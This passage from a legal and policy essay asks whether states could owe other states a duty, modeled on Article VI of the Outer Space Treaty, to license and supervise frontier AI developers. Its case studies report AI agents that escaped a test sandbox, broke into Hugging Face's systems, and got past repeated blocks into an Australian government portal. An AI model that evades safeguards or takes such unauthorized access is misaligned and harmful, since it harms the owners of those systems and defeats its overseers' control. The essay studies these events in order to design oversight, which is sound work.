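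### What the sponsor of a seabed miner owes

The 2011 opinion is the most useful comparison with Article VI. It concerns the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction, which, like outer space, no state may claim. A private company can mine there only if a state that has joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea sponsors it. Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 10,000 people, had sponsored a mining company and was worried about what it might owe if something went wrong.

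The Convention gives sponsors a "responsibility to ensure" that their contractors follow its rules. The tribunal's seabed chamber interpreted this as a duty of due diligence. The sponsor must do its utmost to secure compliance, but a contractor's violation does not by itself put the sponsor in breach. The chamber reasoned that it would be unreasonable to make a state liable for every violation by people under its jurisdiction, but unsatisfactory to rely only on the rule that private conduct is not attributed to the state.

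If a contractor secretly dumps toxic waste despite good laws and regular inspections, the sponsor owes nothing, even if the contractor goes bankrupt before paying for the damage. Some governments had argued that the sponsor should cover whatever the contractor could not, but the chamber rejected this and suggested a trust fund. If the sponsor never sent an inspector, it may have to pay, but the claimant must prove that this failure helped cause the damage. If the failure caused no damage, the sponsor is still responsible for the breach under customary law.

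On the traditional reading of Article VI, a government would be responsible for the company's breach even if its regulator was deceived in the same way. The 2011 opinion supports one premise of Bin Cheng's argument for that reading, namely that a duty to assure something normally requires only due diligence. Any stricter responsibility has to come from the words "for national activities", which have no counterpart in the Convention.

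The chamber still set a demanding standard of care. A sponsoring state must keep laws and administrative measures in force throughout the mining contract and review them to ensure they meet current standards. Riskier activities require more care, so a sponsor must supervise mining more strictly than exploration. The chamber also refused to apply a lower general standard to developing countries, because companies might then seek out lenient sponsors "of convenience".

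A sponsor cannot meet its duty just by signing a contract with the company, partly because outsiders might never see the contract. By analogy, a government that relied entirely on an AI developer's private promises would have trouble showing that it had taken reasonable care. But states accepted the sponsor's duty by treaty, so the opinion does not establish that they owe similar oversight of AI companies, though it is a good guide to what careful oversight would involve.

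### The climate opinion

The ICJ went further toward a general duty over private companies in its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025 on climate change. *A landmark climate verdict*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, notes that the judges were unanimous. They held that states owe the international community as a whole the customary duty to prevent significant transboundary harm.

The ICJ's climate opinion, published in full by the United Nations, covers states' duties over "non-State actors within their jurisdiction or effective control". A University of Auckland commentary quotes a passage under which a state may be responsible if it fails to take "the necessary regulatory and legislative measures" to limit private emissions. The state's breach is its own failure to regulate, because the company's emissions are not the state's act. CWRRR's *The ICJ Says Climate Action is a Legal Duty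 for All Countries* reports that the court found a similar duty in the Paris Agreement.

The court considered only the consequences of wrongful acts, not whether states owe anything for harm from lawful ones. Its opinion therefore gives victims no claim against a government that regulated carefully, however much damage the remaining emissions cause. By contrast, space law requires a launching state to pay for damage from debris that falls to the ground, even if nobody broke a rule.

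Some AI risks resemble climate change more than they resemble a polluted river, because the harm comes from many private sources and reaches every country. A court asked about AI would have much less to rely on than a court asked about climate change, since governments have been negotiating climate treaties for more than three decades and a scientific panel has documented the damage in detail.

### Do these duties reach AI?

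Of these authorities, Corfu Channel has the broadest rule, because it protects the rights of other states in general, not only their environment. If an AI company's agents were breaking into a foreign defense ministry's computers and the company's home government knew, that government would probably have to act. Even this duty is disputed. France and the Netherlands consider it binding in cyberspace, while Britain said in 2021 that state practice had not yet established such a rule there.

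The duty to prevent transboundary harm has a different limit. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention, which the seabed chamber cited, cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". Harm from an AI system that made a foreign chemical plant explode might be covered, but losses from one that emptied foreign bank accounts probably would not be.

It can also be unclear which government should have acted. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the company's liability may be fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled. The two governments could also blame each other. A duty of care can bind both governments, but each would have to do only what it reasonably could about the part it controlled.

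Due diligence avoids one difficulty with attribution. Boutin (2022), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, points out that the general rules attribute human conduct to states, and that a person nominally supervising an autonomous system may have no real influence over the result. Boutin looks instead to the people who designed the system, and argues that a state can be responsible for failures during development. A state complaining about a private developer does not need to resolve this under due diligence, because it can point to what the other state's officials failed to do.

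### The argument from precaution and the right to life

Three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong argue for a broader duty. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, are concerned with human extinction, and their argument has four steps:

1. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but the risk is not zero and the harm would be irreversible.
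2. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. This began as a rule about the environment but is now a general principle of international law.
3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from private companies as well as from officials, and human rights bodies apply it in a precautionary way.
4. States must therefore regulate AI developers now, without waiting for proof.

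The third step has real support. The European Court of Human Rights requires states to regulate dangerous activities, such as running a waste dump near homes. In a 2008 case about mudslides in Russia, it held that the rules must govern "the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of the activity". The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main global treaty on civil and political rights, has called for "continuous supervision" to stop private bodies from taking lives. Both phrases closely resemble the "authorization and continuing supervision" of Article VI. However, the committee was thinking of bodies such as private hospitals and security firms, and the European Court leaves governments considerable freedom over how to protect life.

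#### Is precaution binding law?

The second step is weaker. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge much of the authority against it, including a 2006 World Trade Organization panel that found no authoritative ruling recognizing precaution as a general principle. In 2007, the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst confined the principle to the environment. James Crawford, then a judge of the ICJ, wrote in a 2019 textbook that it can be read as justifying regulation, which is much less than requiring it. Even the seabed chamber found only "a trend" toward making precaution part of customary law.

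The argument does not depend on the general principle. The chamber also held that precaution is part of due diligence, so a state breaches its duty if it treats incomplete science as a reason to ignore "plausible indications of potential risks". If a state has a duty of care over AI developers under the right to life, disagreement among experts alone does not excuse inaction.

Druzin and colleagues also suggest that governments should require developers to fully understand a model's potential adverse effects before selling it. They concede that reversing the burden of proof in this way lacks sufficient international support, and the ICJ declined to reverse it in Pulp Mills. Taken literally, the requirement would keep every large model off the market, because nobody fully understands any of them.

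#### Does the right to life protect people abroad?

The paper relies on a 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which held that a state can be responsible for serious environmental damage that harms people abroad if the activity began on its territory. The paper extends this to any threat to life. But the United States has not ratified the American Convention on Human Rights, and it has long held that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects only people on its own territory. China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it.

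The European Court of Human Rights has also been cautious. In April 2024 it rejected a claim by six young people in Portugal against 32 other countries over those countries' emissions. It held that being affected by a country's emissions did not bring the applicants within that country's jurisdiction.

This limit matters less for extinction, because a threat to everyone includes people in the developer's own country, whom its government must already protect. The limit is a greater problem when a smaller disaster harms only people abroad. If an American model helped someone poison an Asian city's water supply, the victims would have a much weaker human rights claim against the United States than people in Chicago would if their water were poisoned the same way.

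#### How certain must the danger be?

The European Court's usual test, from a 1998 case about police protection, is whether the authorities knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk" to particular people's lives. The risk of extinction from a future AI system would not meet this test. The Human Rights Committee uses a looser standard of "reasonably foreseeable threats" and has expressly endorsed precaution for environmental dangers. Its interpretations carry weight but do not bind states.

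Druzin and colleagues cite *Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which people from low-lying islands complained about rising seas, as evidence that a threat need not be imminent. The UN Human Rights Committee considered harm 10 to 15 years away, but found no violation of the right to life because Australia still had time to protect the islands. It did find that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to family life and culture. A government could similarly argue that it still had time to prevent harm from AI, pointing to the safeguards it planned to introduce.

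The waste-dump cases also involved dangers that engineers understood well, whereas the dangers of AI are less well understood. The precautionary principle partly addresses this difference, but its usual formula, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, requires only "cost-effective" measures. As the paper rightly argues, this means choosing an inexpensive way to reduce the danger, not weighing the danger against the profits from AI. But one government could require incident reports, another could fund safety research, and both could claim to have complied. The precautionary argument therefore makes it hard to justify doing nothing, but it does not show that a state must license AI developers.

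### The Council of Europe's AI convention

A treaty could make the duty more definite. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and countries outside Europe can join.

The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, Article 3 requires each party to address the risks of their AI systems. A party can do this by applying the convention's main obligations to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures" consistent with the convention's purpose, and it must declare which it chooses.

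The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* reproduces three declarations. Norway will apply the main obligations to private companies. The European Union will do the same through its AI Act, for companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU. Ukraine will instead take other appropriate measures, which it did not specify. The treaty allows all three choices, so another country could join without licensing any AI developers.

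The convention has two exceptions that matter for the most advanced models. It does not generally cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer's most capable model may therefore fall outside the convention for months while the company trains and tests it. Parties also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security.

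The convention has no legal force yet. According to the Council of Europe, it takes effect just over three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced, but it is not a member state. As of late October, the Dutch Treaty Database listed no other ratifications, so the convention still needed four more, including at least three from member states. Albania became the 21st signatory in June. The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan have signed but not ratified, and China has not signed.

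### What Article VI has that existing law lacks

The table compares the three kinds of duty, using the traditional reading of Article VI.

| | Space companies under Article VI | Seabed miners | AI developers under general law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company need a state's permission? | Yes | Yes, a state must sponsor it | No general rule |
| Must the state keep supervising? | Yes, expressly | Yes, as part of due diligence | Only as far as reasonable care requires |
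| Is the state responsible if the company deceives a careful regulator? | Yes, if the company's conduct breaks international law | No | No |

A state breaches Article VI merely by letting a company fly a satellite without authorization, whereas letting a company train a powerful AI model without a license is at most evidence of carelessness. The state can respond that it relied on inspections, product safety law or the threat of lawsuits instead.

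Suppose an AI company's agents break into the control system of a foreign port and crash two cranes into each other. The company had found this behavior in testing and hidden the results from its regulator. The port's government would have to show that the regulator should have known or done more, and most of the evidence would be in files it could not see. Corfu Channel would let a court draw inferences from circumstantial evidence, but if the regulator had asked the right questions and received false answers, the claim would probably fail. Under a rule like Article VI, the attack would count as an act of the regulator's state, and the false answers would be no defense.

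To the extent that the existing duty is customary law, it has an advantage over any new treaty because it already binds the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, without either government having to sign anything.

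## What would a similar duty for frontier AI developers require?

A duty modeled on Article VI would require governments to license their companies' largest AI training projects and supervise the resulting models while they remain in use. A government would also have to answer to other states when one of its developers broke an agreed international rule. No government has accepted such a duty. Several proposed treaties would require states to approve or inspect AI training, but none appears to treat a company's breach as its government's own. Existing laws mostly require developers to assess risks and report incidents, but not to get permission before training a model.

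### Which developers would it cover?

Article VI applies to every private activity in space, even the operation of a student satellite. A rule that broad would be unworkable for AI, because students train small models on their laptops every day. A treaty would have to apply only to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

Most proposals use a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which a legal duty applies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the thresholds researchers have suggested, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a training run. The lowest is 10²¹. Robert Trager and colleagues suggested 10²⁴ in 2023. European Union law uses 10²⁵, and California law uses 10²⁶, which is 100,000 times the lowest figure.

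Who needs a license depends on which compute threshold is used. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that drew worldwide attention in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Trager's threshold would cover it, but the European and Californian ones would not.

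A regulator can apply a compute threshold before training starts, since a developer has to plan how many chips to use. But computation is only a rough guide to danger, and better methods let developers build equally capable models with less of it. A test of what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network, measures the danger more directly, but it requires a trained model. A threshold based on revenue is easy to check and spares universities, but a well-funded start-up could train a dangerous model before it earned anything.

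A treaty could use a compute threshold to decide who must apply for a license, and capability tests to decide what conditions the license contains. The threshold should probably go in an annex that governments can amend quickly. Scholefield and colleagues review one proposal under which governments would meet at least once a year to reconsider the threshold, and other researchers want it revised every couple of months.

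### Which state would supervise?

Article VI does not define "the appropriate State Party", a mistake an AI treaty could avoid. Suppose a company headquartered in the United States trains a model in a data center in the United Arab Emirates and sells access to customers in Brazil. The United States can question the engineers, read the company's records and penalize its executives. The Emirates can send an inspector into the data center or cut off its electricity. Brazil can keep the service off its market but has little control over how the company trains the model.

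The best arrangement is probably for the United States to issue the license and for the Emirates to deny large amounts of computing power to any developer without one. Both states would be responsible, as under the broad reading of "national activities" that most space laws follow, but each would know its task. The General Assembly's 2013 recommendations on space law give priority to the state from whose territory a company runs its satellites. For AI, the nearest equivalent to the satellite control room is the office where engineers direct the training, rather than the building that houses the chips.

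Of the existing proposals, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, by Trager and colleagues, comes closest to the structure of Article VI. An international organization would certify governments, rather than companies, for adequate oversight of AI. Certified states would refuse goods made with AI from uncertified countries and could deny those countries advanced chips. A developer that wanted to sell abroad would therefore need a competent regulator at home.

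Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California propose controlling the chips. Their draft agreement bans any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored facilities, which makes the location of the data center much more important. At half their top speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the level above which the agreement bans training. They would need only about a week to reach 10²², where the agreement starts to require approval. The limit on chips would therefore slow down a secret project to train a banned model, but inspectors would need another way to find small unapproved projects.

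### Training, internal use and release

In the best-known AI accident of 2026, agents built on OpenAI's experimental models broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, during an internal test in July. A license that covered only the release of a model would not have applied to that test. The FAA's payload review has the opposite weakness, because it does not cover what happens after launch.

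A developer could instead need permission at each stage. Before training, the regulator would examine security, the isolation of the test environment and who could stop the run. Permission for internal use would cover which systems the model could reach and who would monitor it. Before release, the regulator would examine the safeguards against misuse. It would have to be stricter if the developer planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because nobody can recall them once others have downloaded them.

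No regulator could honestly certify that a model was safe. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, as saying that today's evaluations cannot provide that kind of assurance. They also describe the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that answers biology questions well, for example, may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. A license would therefore mean only that the developer had taken the precautions the regulator required, just as British officials who license a satellite do not promise that it will never hit anything.

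Because the tests are so uncertain, the burden of proof matters a great deal. Righetti assumes that governments must show that a model is dangerous, whereas another proposal in the review requires developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". Licensing usually puts the burden on the applicant, but the voluntary American certificate for space missions starts from a presumption of approval.

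The proposed treaties also differ in whether a frontier developer could get permission to train a model. Scholefield and colleagues would allow training above their threshold, subject to audits of the model and of the company's security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would ban frontier development by prohibiting all training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments would license smaller models, approving and monitoring training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

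### How would a government supervise a changing model?

A satellite's license can describe its orbit and require the operator to get approval before changing it. A model is harder to describe in a license because its developer can train it further, connect it to the internet or run thousands of copies of it as agents. Any of these can make the model more dangerous without creating a new product.

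The license would have to list which changes need fresh approval. More training is an obvious one, and California's law already counts the computation used in retraining toward its threshold, according to the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). Removing safeguards for a test should also require approval. California is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and its Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company deliberately leaves protections off its models while training and experimenting with them.

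A duty to report incidents would not be enough. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. Until then, the company would have had nothing to report. Moriba Jah's remedy for satellites, a license that requires the operator to share data, would help too. The data could include records of which outside computers a developer's agents had contacted.

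The same records would help after an accident. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has called for independent investigations of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions for investigators, including which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they tried to deceive people, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behavior. METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. An inquiry could easily fail if the developer had kept no training records, so a license should require them.

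Supervision of a satellite ends with its disposal. For a model that stays on the developer's computers, the equivalent of disposal is deleting it or shutting it down. If the developer has published the weights, its government can no longer supervise every copy, and nearly all of the government's influence comes before release.

### What rules would the companies have to follow?

Article VI relies on the Outer Space Treaty's other rules, such as the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. No comparable treaty sets out what an AI developer must not do. If governments copied Article VI alone, they would be accepting responsibility for breaches of rules that mostly do not exist.

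General international law would fill only part of the gap. It forbids a state to coerce another state in its internal affairs, for example, but an agent that breaks into a foreign computer to look for information may not be coercing anyone. The treaty would therefore need at least a short list of prohibitions. One could bar a developer's systems from entering computers in another country without permission, and another could bar them from helping anyone build biological or chemical weapons. The intrusion rule would be fairly easy to apply, because a computer's owner usually knows whether they gave permission. A rule that models must remain "under human control" would be much vaguer, and governments would probably argue about its meaning as they do about "due regard" in space.

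A numerical limit on training is clearer still, but it leaves open when the limit should end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at comparable treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. Finke recommends keeping the limit for a fixed period, after which a new international organization would set the conditions for safe development.

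Finke would also let a government withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, such as a country outside the agreement catching up. The notice period would be four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken so far. The Outer Space Treaty requires a year's notice. A short period makes sense for a technology that changes so quickly, but if the treaty included an attribution clause, a government that expected trouble could also end its responsibility for its companies within four months.

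### Would the state answer for the company's acts?

The drafters would have to decide whether a state answered for what the developer did or only for how well it had overseen the developer. They could settle this much more clearly than the drafters of Article VI did. A clause for full attribution might read: "The conduct of a developer under a state's jurisdiction, in training or operating a covered model, shall be considered an act of that state." This would very likely meet the International Court of Justice's requirement that states clearly express any special rule of attribution. A clause for a duty of due diligence could instead require each state to "take all reasonable measures to ensure" that its developers followed the rules.

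The attribution clause should cover unlicensed developers as well as licensed ones. Otherwise, a government could avoid responsibility for a company by never licensing it, or by failing to notice that it needed a license.

None of the four proposals appears to include an attribution clause. Trager and colleagues would punish poor oversight by withdrawing a country's certificate, which would also end its access to foreign markets. Scholefield and colleagues rely on audits and the power to pause development. Scher and colleagues list sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, action to disrupt a dangerous project. Finke expects the main consequence of a violation to be damage to a government's reputation.

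The likely reason is that these proposals aim to prevent a catastrophe as severe as human extinction, after which no one could bring a legal claim. Attribution is more relevant to accidents after which governments could still bring claims. Even without attribution, a state that joined one of these treaties and then failed to inspect a data center as promised would be responsible for that failure under the ordinary rules of state responsibility.

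If the main aim were to compensate victims, a liability clause like Article VII would work better than either, because it does not require a breach.

### How close do existing laws come?

The table measures the main laws against the parts of Article VI, as they stand in December 2026.

| | Which developers or services does it cover? | Must they get permission? | What oversight follows? |
|---|---|---|---|
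| EU AI Act | Stricter duties normally start above 10²⁵ FLOP | No | Risk assessments and incident reports; the European Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| California's SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | No | A published safety plan, incident reports and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, from January 2027 | No | Incident reports within 72 hours and a new state oversight office |
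| China's 2023 rules | Generative AI services for the Chinese public | In practice yes, before the public launch of most chatbots | Inspections and orders to correct or suspend a service |
| US federal law | No general law on frontier models | No | Mostly voluntary testing |

China's rules come closest to authorization. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. But the rules exempt research and development that does not reach the public in mainland China, and they largely concern the content chatbots might produce for Chinese users. They would do little to stop an unreleased model from breaking into a company's computer systems abroad.

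The EU has the strongest supervisory powers. Its AI Office can demand documents, test models and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It gained these powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu reports that more than 30 providers received them. Citing Euronews, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had to answer questions about incidents that summer because the office found their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

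The EU law's weakness is that its duties depend on a developer putting a model on the European market. Huxiu points out that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before that point. Lawyers disagree about what this means for the Hugging Face incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report it but that companies may not have to report future incidents. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) says that the company filed a report but may not have had to. A law modeled on Article VI would avoid this dispute by covering training itself.

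California's SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. But the law treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer is also reportable, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that hurt nobody could therefore fall outside both categories.

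New York's legislature originally voted to forbid the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have been a real restriction on conduct, though without a license requirement, but the final version of the RAISE Act dropped it and followed California's approach. Illinois has gone a little further in that its AI safety act, according to Huxiu, expressly covers development. The main disclosure duties in the American state laws still begin when a company deploys a model.

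President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Computer-crime law applies to AI companies in principle, but the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that no court has decided how the main federal statute applies to frontier models. The firm considers *United States v. Morris* (1991) a useful precedent. In that case, an appeals court upheld the conviction of a programmer whose self-copying program spread across a network without further direction. Prosecuting a developer after a break-in could punish carelessness or worse, but it is a poor substitute for examining the test beforehand.

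### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure agreement on common principles for AI, called the Manchester Compact. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails" for the compact. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to step in when it goes wrong. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

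The guardrail on intervention could become a rule for developers' conduct, and the guardrails on reporting and independent checks would provide some of the continuing supervision Article VI requires. The outline does not mention licenses, divide the work between countries, or make a state responsible for its companies. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish more detailed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, so some of this could change.

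Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek an international agreement before introducing its own AI law. It will therefore have no domestic system for licensing AI to offer as a model, though it could offer one for satellites. The agreement would probably not be binding either, but this is less of a drawback than it seems because Article VI itself began as one paragraph of a non-binding resolution.

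### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to California's complaint, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 that lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and service credentials, and told the police before it knew whose agents they were. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) reports that OpenAI identified the agents as its own five days later.

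Another country would first have to show that the attack had wronged it. Both companies are American, although Hugging Face has French founders and a large office in Paris. France could not claim for an American company's losses merely because the company had an office there. If some of the stolen data was on a server in France, however, France would at least have an argument, because its official view is that a state which penetrates French computer systems violates French sovereignty.

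#### A claim for lack of due diligence

Today, France would have to argue that the United States had failed to take reasonable care. Just Security suggests that states arguably owe this duty for AI agents developed on their territory, and that it covers harm to foreign companies and individuals as well as governments. France would need to show that American officials knew or should have known of the danger and could reasonably have done more. It could point out that no federal law required anyone to inspect OpenAI's test environment.

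California's complaint would be useful to France. In it, the attorney general's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. Under the general rules of state responsibility, that office is an organ of the United States, so an American authority has described a danger on American soil. But the complaint contains allegations, not findings. It mainly concerns what OpenAI could have foreseen and would not prove that any official knew of the danger before July. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

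France's claim over the July incident would therefore probably fail. A claim over a similar attack in December would be much stronger, since the United States could no longer argue that it had no warning. The complaint alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A government that heard this and changed nothing would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care.

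#### A claim under full attribution

Under a clause that worked the way Article VI is traditionally read, the break-in would be an act of the United States. France would have to prove only that OpenAI's agents did it, which OpenAI has acknowledged, and that the break-in violated a rule binding on the United States. The United States would probably owe France an apology, assurances that it would prevent a repeat, and compensation for any loss France could prove.

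The main dispute would then be whether any rule prohibits the break-in. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can violate, so in its view the break-in might be lawful even if American soldiers had carried it out. An express ban on entering foreign computers without permission would resolve this dispute and give France a straightforward case.

No such clause exists, and governments' statements make it hard to argue that customary international law has created an equivalent rule. In the positions collected by the CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defense center, Brazil says that cyberspace has no special rule of attribution. Australia gives the usual examples of conduct attributable to a state, and a test that OpenAI ran for its own purposes fits none of them.

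#### Australia's case

Australia has a more direct grievance than France. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medicine spending got past repeated blocks and into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) records Anthony Albanese's statement that the agent read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Albanese called the portal's contents non-sensitive and had no evidence that the agent had reached personal information. (California's complaint refers to foreign government databases "storing sensitive health information", which sounds considerably worse if it means the same incident.)

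Hall reports in *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* that OpenAI discovered the breach in August but did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed a public mailbox. Under due diligence, Australia would struggle to blame the United States for the break-in itself, because it happened before the Hugging Face attack had alerted anyone. If American officials learned of the breach in August, Australia could complain that they should have passed on a warning, as Albania should have warned the British ships, but there is no public evidence that they knew. Under full attribution, OpenAI's delay would also count as the United States' own, and it would be a separate violation if a treaty required prompt warnings.

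Albanese took the matter up with OpenAI, telephoning its chief executive, Sam Altman. He also set up a task force and sought advice on whether to involve the federal police. Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reports that the inquiry would consider whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI with a crime.

Australia is a close American ally and a worthwhile market, so Altman had good reason to take the call, but he might not take one from a poorer country. GovInsider's *What the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach means for governments* warns that a small state may be unable to readily compel anyone to act, even where someone is responsible for such an incident. Full attribution would at least let that state complain to the American government, which could not reply that the matter was between the state and OpenAI.

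## Would such a duty work for AI?

A duty to license and supervise AI developers could work for as long as training the most capable models takes thousands of specialized chips, which governments can count. But better training methods keep reducing the number of chips a dangerous model needs, and the duty would work less well for published models. The objections about hidden training, published models, unskilled regulators and overbearing governments would apply to any law that licensed AI developers. State responsibility adds its own problems. There are few international rules on AI to break, the leading governments have a lot to lose, and a government that must answer for a company may want to protect it.

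### Can governments see the training?

A rocket launch is hard to hide, and in 2025 there was only about one every 28 hours. AI training happens indoors, and nobody outside the building can tell what the chips are computing.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that frontier training needs huge sites that only five to ten companies can afford. Many steps in the chip supply chain have just one to three suppliers. By comparison, 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of countries that restricts nuclear exports.

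*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) shows that smaller sites are much harder to find. A data center with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks odd on such a small building. One program for classifying satellite images found every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that level. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of coolers as a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Yet 1,000 H100s running at half their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a standard format for training, could perform 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in EU law, in only about eight months.

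*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends tracking the chips instead of the buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That would still be enough for a hundred hidden sites of 10,000 chips each.

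Most of this research concerns treaties that would ban some kinds of training, under which governments might cheat. A duty modeled on Article VI would be easier to meet, because each government would need to know only what the companies in its own country are doing. It could make them declare their chips, compare the declarations with electricity bills, and send inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a data center needs many specialized parts besides chips, so suppliers' records would help too. Other countries would need satellites mainly to check that the government was meeting this duty.

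Tracing an AI accident to a country may be harder than finding a data center. A rocket's path shows where it took off. But when Hugging Face reported an attack by AI agents to the police, it did not know whose agents they were.

Counting chips will also become less useful. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take 1,000 in about two years at the slowest rate, or about seven months at the fastest. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, or let a model work longer on each question. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that compute thresholds can miss both methods. Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would cover smaller companies and sites that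 are harder to detect.

### Models that nobody can recall

Article VI requires continuing supervision, which is impossible once a developer has published a model's weights. According to Barnett, the weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A model that took 10,000 chips or more to train can run on a few. Even a developer that had never published its weights could not prove to a foreign government that it had deleted every copy.

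A regulator can still act before publication. Belfield suggests that the regulator could eventually use independent tests to decide whether to allow a release, and could demand more tests or stronger safeguards first. The tests would have to cover how other people might modify the model afterward. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training that can remove safeguards, typically takes less than 1% of the computation used for the original training.

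Space law also has a rule for objects beyond anyone's control. A launching state remains liable for a satellite after its batteries die or its owner sells it, and a state could similarly remain liable for a model that one of its companies had published. But this rule only covers payment for damage, not supervision. It would also be far more expensive for AI, because a dead satellite is one object on a fairly predictable path, while thousands of people can copy a published model and use it for different purposes.

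A fairer rule would make the developer's state responsible for the decision to publish a model's weights, and leave each user's state to deal with what that user did. Governments would still have a strong reason to block a dangerous release. The rule would most burden countries such as China, where DeepSeek and other companies publish their weights.

Requiring permission to publish a model's weights doesn't help if someone steals them, so a license would also need security conditions. In 2024 Belfield wrote that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organization. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not a capable foreign government.

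### Do regulators know enough?

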